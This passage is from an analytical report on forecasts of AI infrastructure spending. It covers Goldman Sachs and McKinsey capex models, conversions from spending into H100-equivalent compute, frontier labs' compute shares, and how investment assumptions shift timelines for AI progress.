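The $1.1 trillion does not depend on growth in demand. Part of it is probably replacement spending, since McKinsey assumes operators replace AI chips every four years, according to MUFG's notes on the chart. If so, a split based on added capacity puts too little spending in the later years, when more chips are old enough to replace.

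### Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion

A year later, Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, built a model in which AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and totals about $7.6 trillion. They work at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which is separate from the research division that produced the bank's $1 trillion estimate for 2026. They call the model a scenario framework, not a forecast.

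The two end points imply growth of 16% a year, but spending that grew steadily at that rate would add up to only $6.9 trillion. To reach $7.6 trillion, spending must grow faster in the early years and more slowly later. A forecaster who knew only the first and last years would miss this change in growth.

The model starts from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data center sales, which it treats as 75% of all spending on AI computing. It then adds the buildings and power that the chips need. Each chip draws 3 kilowatts (kW), or 3.6 kW with cooling and other overheads. In 2026, 15% of the data center space already exists, so its cost drops out. The cost of one chip installed in 2026 can be rebuilt from these assumptions:

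| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and its share of the server | | $80,500 |
| Data center | 3.6 kW × $15,000 × 85% | $45,900 |
| Power supply | 3.6 kW × $2,500 | $9,000 |
| Total | | $135,400 |

At that cost, $765 billion pays for about 5.7 million chips, and computing equipment accounts for about $455 billion of it.

Lee and Greenbaum vary the cost of data centers from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt, with a central value of $15 million. In the rebuilt figures, that range moves the 2026 total from about $696 billion to $834 billion, and the six-year total by roughly $0.6 trillion in either direction. They also report current estimates of $15 million to $20 million per megawatt for new AI data centers, so their central value is at the low end.

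Lee and Greenbaum consider chip lifetime the most influential assumption because it can change multi-year totals by hundreds of billions of dollars. If chips last four years, operators must replace the $455 billion of 2026 equipment in 2030, but if they last six, the replacement comes in 2032, after the period ends. Replacing that equipment should cost well under $455 billion because new chips do the same work for less money.

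This argument assumes that operators want a fixed amount of computing power. The baseline takes chip purchases from sales forecasts, so a shorter chip lifetime would leave its spending unchanged and reduce the computing power that the spending adds. The evidence on lifetime is also mixed. Rental prices for older Nvidia chips are high enough to suggest that they last five or six years or more, but Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that a capacity shortage could explain those prices.

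Some buyers are moving from Nvidia's chips to custom chips, which can be cheaper partly because Nvidia keeps about 75% of its sales as gross profit. Suppose buyers moved a fifth of their computing budget to chips that cost 40% less for the same work. If they bought the same amount of computing power, the six-year total would fall by a little under $0.4 trillion. If they spent the savings on more chips, the total would hardly change. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is closer to the second case.

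Delays mostly change the yearly figures. If the same $7.6 trillion were spread over seven years instead of six, the average would fall from $1.27 trillion a year to $1.09 trillion.

The Goldman Sachs total is 46% larger than McKinsey's $5.2 trillion, but the two cover different periods, with McKinsey's running from 2025 to 2030. For the five years they share, the totals are about $6 trillion and $4.7 trillion, so Goldman's is 29% larger. Over a third of the 46% gap therefore comes from the choice of years.

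### Forecasts for distant years

Nobody can fully check a forecast for 2033 until 2034, and by then the publisher will probably have changed its categories several times. Early results are little help in choosing between forecasts. Suppose two firms start from the same $100 billion market, and one expects growth of 30% a year and the other 40%. After one year their forecasts differ by 8%, less than the 19% by which Gartner raised its 2025 total in four months. After ten years, one forecast is more than twice the other. A forecaster should therefore ask for the yearly path as well as the final number, because a path such as McKinsey's yearly capacity additions can be checked every year.

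Forecasts are even harder to check when they come with conditions. An expert quoted in IT Brew's *Is $7 trillion really the magic number* (2025) said that $7 trillion was "not out of bounds" in an idealized situation with a consistent demand curve. If spending came to half that amount, the expert could fairly say that demand had changed.

Planners need long horizons anyway, because power lines and buildings take years to finish and decades to pay for. Lee and Greenbaum note that companies typically write off data center buildings over about 20 years and power equipment over 25 or more. OpenAI has contracted with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW between 2028 and 2032 for a new data center, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*, from 钛媒体. The utility has to prepare for that demand now, though nobody knows how much computing power OpenAI will want in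 2032. McKinsey advises companies to build in stages and check the return at each one. That way, they can use a long-range estimate to decide how much land and power to reserve, and recent demand to decide how many servers to buy.

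## Converting spending into computing power

A forecaster who has a yearly spending figure for one buyer can turn it into computing power with a single formula:

H100e bought = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ cost per H100e

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024. A chip that calculates 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. The buyer's new total is its existing stock plus its purchases, minus any chips it retires.

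Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, applied this method to the largest American buyers. The forecast, from April 2025, is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research by 2027. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. AI servers had taken 55% of its spending the year before, and Dean assumed that the share would rise to 70%:

$80 billion × 70% = $56 billion

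$56 billion ÷ $23,000 = 2.4 million H100e

Dean also estimated that Microsoft held 13% of the world's 8.5 million H100e before these purchases, or about 1.1 million. Microsoft would therefore have finished 2025 with about 3.5 million H100e, minus any it retired.

### Checking the inputs against later data

The announced $80 billion was much too low. Microsoft's capex, by its own definition, was $72.4 billion in the second half of 2025 alone. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, it spent about $85 billion on cash purchases and new finance leases. If at least half of that fell in the first six months of 2025, the total for the calendar year was at least about $115 billion, 44% above the announced figure.

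The 70% share was probably too high. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce estimates worldwide AI server revenue in 2026 at about $479 billion, half of the $957 billion that nine cloud companies will spend on capex. Other buyers take some of those servers, so the nine companies' share is probably below half. Alphabet's share is 65%, but that includes networking and ordinary servers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some capex pays for future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts, or for maintaining existing systems.

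The price of $23,000 looks more surprising, because Dean estimated that Microsoft had paid $39,000 per H100e in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, the price would have fallen only to $30,000. But later data support the lower price. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of the year, so buyers added about 13 million that year. Dividing IDC's figure of $318 billion for AI infrastructure spending in 2025 by that number gives about $24,000 per H100e.

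| Inputs for Microsoft in 2025 | Capex | AI server share | Cost per H100e | H100e bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | $80 billion | 70% | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Later data, lower share | $115 billion | 50% | $24,000 | 2.4 million |
| Later data, higher share | $115 billion | 65% | $24,000 | 3.1 million |

Dean's answer may have been right only because the errors in capex and server share cancelled out. A forecaster who corrected the capex but kept the 70% server share would get almost 3.4 million.

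Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips provide a check on Dean's estimates for other companies. Dean's figures imply that Google had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.7 million. Epoch AI, which counts chips from the date of sale, estimates roughly 5 million for Google and 2.3 million for Meta. Differences of about 20% in either direction are small for a forecast built from announced budgets.

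Retiring old chips has little effect on total computing power while the stock of chips is growing fast. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, chips more than four years old make up about 2% of the total, so scrapping all of them would barely change it. If growth slowed to 30% a year, chips of that age would eventually make up 35% of the total, and the assumed lifetime of a chip would become one of the most important inputs to the estimate.

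### Price against quantity

In October 2026 TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in cloud companies' capex in 2027 from 50% to 60%. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce linked the higher outlook to costlier servers, shortages of components and the advance payments that some suppliers want. None of those reasons means more computing power. To separate price from quantity, a forecaster divides one growth factor by the other:

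growth in hardware = (1 + growth in spending) ÷ (1 + growth in price) − 1

If spending rises 60% and prices rise 25%, buyers get 1.60 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 times as much hardware. A price rise of about 6.7% would offset TrendForce's entire revision, because 1.60 ÷ 1.067 is 1.50.

Advance payments further reduce the amount of hardware that arrives in a given year. Suppose buyers spend 5% of their 2027 capex on parts that arrive in 2028, and made no such payments in 2026. Hardware would then grow by 22% in 2027 instead of 28%. A forecaster should count the prepaid money in 2028.

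The next difficulty is deciding what counts as a unit of hardware. Three growth rates for 2026 differ widely:

| What grows in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Capex of nine cloud companies, TrendForce | 106% |
| AI servers shipped, TrendForce | 32% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, at Epoch AI's trend since 2024 | About 150% |

Forecasters who rely on server shipments would miss most of the growth in computing power, because newer servers hold more powerful chips. Counting chips also understates the growth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e.

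A forecast of computing power has to account for spending growth, price rises and the usual improvement in chips. If buyers spent 60% more in 2027 and chips became 30% more cost-effective, as in the past, they would buy 108% more computing power. If shortages added 25% to the price on top of that trend, they would buy 66% more. The 28% figure accounts for the price rise but assumes hardware of unchanged quality, so it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast of computing power.

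Higher prices also help to explain why Dean's worldwide forecast for 2026 was too low by a larger percentage for spending than for chips. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centers and 25 million new H100e. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment for the year at $1 trillion, two-thirds more. If sales follow Epoch AI's trend, buyers will add about 33 million H100e, a third more than Dean expected. The spending per H100e would be about $30,000, including buildings and power, compared with $24,000 in Dean's forecast. The comparison is rough because Goldman Sachs's total includes investment beyond data centers.

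### Starting from chips

Counting chips avoids having to estimate what share of capex goes to AI. The database in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how many AI chips of each type companies have sold and how much computing power those chips provide. By these estimates, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

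The best argument for starting from chips is that buyers cannot get more of them than factories can make. When buyers compete for a fixed supply, extra spending raises prices. Dean therefore forecast production separately, multiplying yearly growth of 1.65 times in chip output by 1.35 times in chip efficiency to get about 2.2 times. Dean expected bottlenecks in advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI later identified the same two as the limits on production in 2025. But Dean underestimated how fast suppliers could expand, and the computing power that buyers added grew 2.7-fold that year.

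Chip counts have their own problems. Nvidia reports its sales in dollars, so an analyst who starts from its accounts has to assume an average price. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and a few weeks by the end of that year. Chipmakers may also record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, well before they reach a data center.

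H100e figures can overstate how much computing power new chips provide for training. Epoch AI converts chips into H100e by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but many developers train models in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. According to the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, older Nvidia chips run 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while the new Rubin chips run them 4.4 times as fast. An H100e count based on 8-bit speed would therefore overstate Rubin's power for 16-bit training by a factor of 2.2.

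When applied to serving users, the same unit errs in the other direction and understates growth. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which often limit a finished model's speed more than arithmetic does. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many AI agents companies can run should use the index, and a forecast of training should use arithmetic speed in the format that developers train in.

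Chip sales are the better starting point for estimating computing power now and over the next year or so, because manufacturers have already booked most of their output. Spending forecasts become more useful further ahead, when suppliers have had time to build new factories. Using both methods for the same year is a good check, since a large gap between the results usually means the assumed price is wrong.

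### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Total computing power is a poor guide to what any one lab can do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest, mostly from those same companies. Microsoft's capex therefore partly reflects OpenAI's computing power and partly reflects other customers' demand for Microsoft's cloud.

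Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference. The last column divides each median estimate by the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
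| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The total share would be 31% with the faster installation times above and 51% with the slower ones. Either way, a large part of the computing power that hyperscalers' capex buys goes to other uses. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud division, which rents much of it to outside customers. By third-party estimates, Meta was using about half of its chips in mid-2025 for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

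The estimate of OpenAI's computing power is the firmest of the large ones because OpenAI disclosed how much electricity its data centers can draw. Their capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted those figures into H100 equivalents using the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably had. Power capacity tripled each year while computing power quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

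OpenAI's share of the world total has risen faster than Dean expected. Dean put it at 5% at the end of 2024 and projected that the leading company's share would grow 1.5 times a year. That would give OpenAI 7.5% at the end of 2025, but the table shows 11%. Such gains cannot continue for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world total, so a forecaster should not extend a lab's recent growth for many years without checking how much computing power would be left for everyone else.

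### What the labs pay

Starting from labs' own spending on computing power seems simpler, because forecasters can skip capex and ownership. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. The company spent a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

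To convert rent into chips, a forecaster needs the hourly price per chip. If OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e. Spending $16 billion on that capacity works out to about $18,000 per H100e for the year, or $2 an hour. At the same price, Anthropic's third-quarter bill would cover about 2.2 million H100e.

But Anthropic paid more than that for some of its capacity. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing, puts the quarter's cost at $9.9 billion. Of that, $5 billion was for short-term computing, which cost much more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much, the $9.9 billion would have paid for about 1.7 million H100e, a quarter fewer. Rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so even under the long-term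 contracts Anthropic may have paid more for the same capacity than OpenAI did in 2025.

Comparing two labs' spending in the same year can also give the wrong ratio of their computing power. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, but Epoch AI's median estimates give Anthropic 68% as much computing power by December. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic's spending may have grown most towards the end of the year. A full year's bill reflects average capacity over the 12 months, so it understates a fast-growing lab's capacity in December.

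### From one lab to one model

Only part of a lab's computing power trains models. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. Most of the research share went to experiments and unreleased models. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference. Dean projected that the leading lab of 2027 would use about 20% of its computing power each for training runs, serving customers and generating artificial training data, and 35% for experiments.

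The last conversion is from chips to operations:

training compute = H100e × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Dean assumed that training achieves 40% of that peak, which gives about 3.1 × 10^21 operations per H100e over 90 days. Applied to Anthropic at the end of 2025, with two plausible but invented shares, the whole chain looks like this:

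| Step | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World's running computing power | | 16 million H100e |
| Anthropic's use | 7.4% | 1.19 million H100e |
| Research and development | 50%, assumed | 595,000 H100e |
| Final training of one model | 25%, assumed | 149,000 H100e |
| Training for 90 days | | 4.6 × 10^26 operations |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. The chain above gives almost five times 10^26 operations, although each step looks reasonable and the first two rest on careful estimates.

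Most of the error probably comes from the 25%. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100 equivalents for 90 days, less than 3% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could also have trained several models at once or finished the runs in less than 90 days. Experiments can easily take up the rest of the research share, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

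Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, and Nesov argues that Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that the statement does include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. If so, a forecaster cannot correct the chain once and reuse it, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

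In the same discussion, Nesov explained how an outside estimate had gone wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. A standard approximation reproduces that guess:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and a token is a short piece of text. Many large models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them:

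6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10^26

After Kaplan's post, Nesov lowered the estimates to 450 billion parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the earlier figure. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a smaller model is also trained on less text, so the 31% cut in parameters alone roughly halves the result.

Nesov had inferred the size of Anthropic's models partly from its prices and the profit it probably makes. That inference depends on how efficiently the chips run. Nesov had assumed 60–70% of peak speed and now guesses about 40%. At the lower efficiency, the same cost per token implies a smaller model. Anthropic's prices were public, so the mistake came from the assumptions used to estimate training compute from them.

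A forecaster who starts from spending should therefore usually stop at a lab's total computing power, where estimates are uncertain by a factor of about two, rather than estimate the size of a single training run. Labs may provide better data on the later steps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of the company's computing power as one of three measures it has begun to share. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, which would make the reported split between training, experiments and customers much easier to trust.

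## How investment figures enter forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster who has estimated a lab's computing power still has to link it to a date. Forecasts of AI progress use investment to do this in three ways. Some extend past growth in spending. Some cap spending, for example at a share of GDP or company income. Others calculate how much people would choose to invest, rather than taking an investment figure as an input.

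Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. If training budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

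### Spending as a trend

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 that length, called the time horizon, doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to the trend if spending on computing power grew more slowly.

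They first estimated OpenAI's research computing from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so some of its spending appears in public tax filings, and the rest came from Epoch AI's estimates. They left out inference, assuming that it cost nothing in 2018 and 2022. To turn dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as the lab spends more computing power on experiments, although new ideas may get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research computing, the result is simple:

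growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research computing power

The constant *c* comes from past data. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, but the trend flattened for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

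For future spending, the forecast uses OpenAI's own projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. On those projections, computing power grows roughly along its old trend until about 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Reliability | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |
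| One-week tasks, if returns to computing power diminish | 50% | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the climb falls in the slow years after 2028.

These dates depend on how fast spending grows and barely on its level, so estimates that were 30% too high in every year would leave them unchanged. A series that combines two kinds of record can distort the growth rate. If the 2025 estimates were double the true figure and the 2018 filings were right, spending that grew fourfold a year would appear to grow 4.4-fold, and the forecast growth in the time horizon would be about 7% too low.

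OpenAI's more recent plans imply a mild slowdown. The company expects its data center capacity to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep improving as they did in 2024 and 2025, computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a seven-month doubling time would become eight months.

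Other trend forecasts are cruder. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, describes one that extrapolates frontier labs' revenue. That revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but notes that growth eventually levelled off in every earlier fast-growing technology sector.

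### Spending as a ceiling

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example of a ceiling. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system as capable as a human brain, and then asked when somebody could afford it:

affordable training = largest budget for one run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that a company would spend up to about $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. That amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050.

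The 1% limit applies to one training run, so comparing it with capex is a mistake. Goldman Sachs's estimate of $581 billion for US AI investment in 2026 is almost 2% of US GDP, but no known training run has cost close to 1%, or about $300 billion. At the rental price used in the last section, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. Other labs may have spent more on their largest runs. Even so, total investment could pass hundreds of billions of dollars while the cost of Anthropic's typical run stayed below Cotra's figure for 2025.

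The growth rate of training budgets affects the timing of the slowdown more than the exact spending ceiling does. A budget that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years, as on Cotra's path, reaches a $300 billion ceiling in about 16 years. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.5-fold growth a year, it gets there in under five. Doubling the ceiling would delay the slowdown by two years on Cotra's path, but by only about six months at Epoch AI's rate.

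Forecasters have also predicted limits on compute growth too early. An older CSET report argued that computing power could not keep growing at its recent rate for long, because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Since 2020, training compute among the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold. A limit based on cost is a guess about how much investors will pay, and they will pay more if AI earns more. Limits based on company income have the same weakness, because hyperscalers whose capex exceeds their operating cash flow can still borrow, at least for a while.

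### Spending as a result of the model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy that calculates AI investment instead of taking it as given. An imaginary planner decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, AI research and ordinary capital, with the aim of making consumption as valuable as possible over time. The calculation runs in a loop:

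1. Investment adds computing power and improves chips and algorithms.
2. More effective computing power lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do at work.
3. Automation raises output.
4. Higher output leaves more to invest, and the prospect of further automation makes investing more attractive.

Building quickly costs extra in the model, which keeps the planner from buying everything at once. Users can also add uncertainty about how much computing power automation needs, which tends to reduce investment.

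A forecaster can therefore use a headline figure to check GATE, but not as an input. If the planner would invest far more than companies do, the users' settings may be too optimistic, or companies may doubt returns that the planner assumes. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because companies do not act like a single planner and GATE leaves out competition between them. GATE also leaves out the supply of training data and treats all algorithmic progress as one number. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median settings.

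The AI Futures Project's model uses yearly estimates of the leading lab's staff and of the computing power it has for training models, running experiments and running AI coders. In December 2025 the group lowered its growth estimates because it expected limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. The change made its median date for a "superhuman coder" about a year later. Counting computing power for experiments, which the group's earlier model had ignored, added roughly another year.

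Together these account for about two years of a five-year delay, from January 2027 to December 2031. A smaller expected boost from AI assistance added two more years, and other revised estimates added one.

### What an error costs

Suppose a milestone needs a fixed amount of computing power, and the supply grows *g*-fold a year. If a forecaster overstates today's supply *k*-fold, the milestone appears too early by

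ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

The formula gives the time the real supply takes to grow *k*-fold. At fourfold annual growth, doubling takes half a year. The last column below uses *k* = 3.6, the ratio of the largest to the smallest headline figure for 2026.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Overstated by 25% | Overstated twofold | Overstated 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
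| 2.5-fold | 0.2 years | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 4-fold | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |

An error in the starting figure therefore moves the forecast date only slightly while growth is fast, but much more when growth slows. The correction of OpenAI's revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion was big news, but if revenue is extrapolated at 4.1-fold annual growth, a starting figure 40% too high moves the date by only about three months.

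An error in the growth rate compounds. After three years, computing power that triples annually is 3.4 times as large as computing power that doubles annually from the same starting point. A 100-fold increase takes 4.2 years at the higher rate and 6.6 years at the lower one, and the gap is wider for larger increases.

Overstating computing power shifts a forecast less when algorithms are also improving, because better algorithms get more out of each unit of computing power. If algorithmic efficiency grows *a*-fold a year regardless of spending, the shift becomes ln *k* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *a*) years. With computing power growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, a twofold overstatement of computing power shifts the forecast by about three months instead of six.

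### Does computing power drive progress?

How much investment figures matter to a forecast of AI progress depends on where algorithmic gains come from. In 2024 Epoch AI credited about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, so slower spending also delays algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this link fails if AI systems can speed up algorithmic research without more chips.

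Estimates of the algorithmic share vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, computing power would account for between 31% and 71% of the combined growth across that interval. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 1.9-fold a year.

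Some methods help mainly at large scale, and Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Such an algorithm is worth little to a lab that can't afford large runs, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on spending. Davidson thinks this effect is small under the measure of progress that companies probably use.

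Events in 2026 strengthened the case that progress can speed up without a matching rise in training budgets. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code, a measure of how badly each model predicts that code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's total spending on computing grew at about the same rate as before, roughly tripling in 2026. But the company may have moved more of its computing power into pretraining, the stage that this loss measures.

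METR found a similar acceleration at Anthropic, which was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models. Most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative is missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

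Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to look at, because experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

To double the pace of progress, a lab would need 3.5 times the research labour with the same chips, but only twice the labour if it also doubled its computing power. A lab whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy more chips. Allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but the objection is good, and it would make spending on research computing more informative than the cost of any single training run.

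Some forecasters have already changed their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a lab's human researchers in 2027, and METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. They read it as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, far sooner than a 2050 median based on training budgets.

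Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. In their example, the lab uses 64% for this research before the cap, so the cap cuts its research computing by about three-quarters.

The table below shows how much this dispute affects forecasts. It starts with a milestone that is five years away if training budgets and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3.5-fold a year, then lowers budget growth to twofold a year. Chips improve 1.49-fold a year throughout.

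| Assumption about algorithms | Budgets grow 3.5-fold | Budgets grow 2-fold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains continue whatever the lab spends | 5.0 years | 6.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Gains slow in proportion to computing power | 5.0 years | 7.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Gains continue and AI doubles their logarithmic rate | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 0.5 years |

In this example, the same news about spending delays the milestone by anywhere from six months to more than two and a half years. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress brings it forward by a year and a half, even if budgets grow as before.

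## How past projections turned out

How much weight a new projection deserves depends partly on how earlier ones of the same kind turned out. The scores below are ratios:

score = forecast ÷ outcome

A forecaster who expected half of what happened scores 0.5, and one who expected twice as much scores 2.

### Scoring rules

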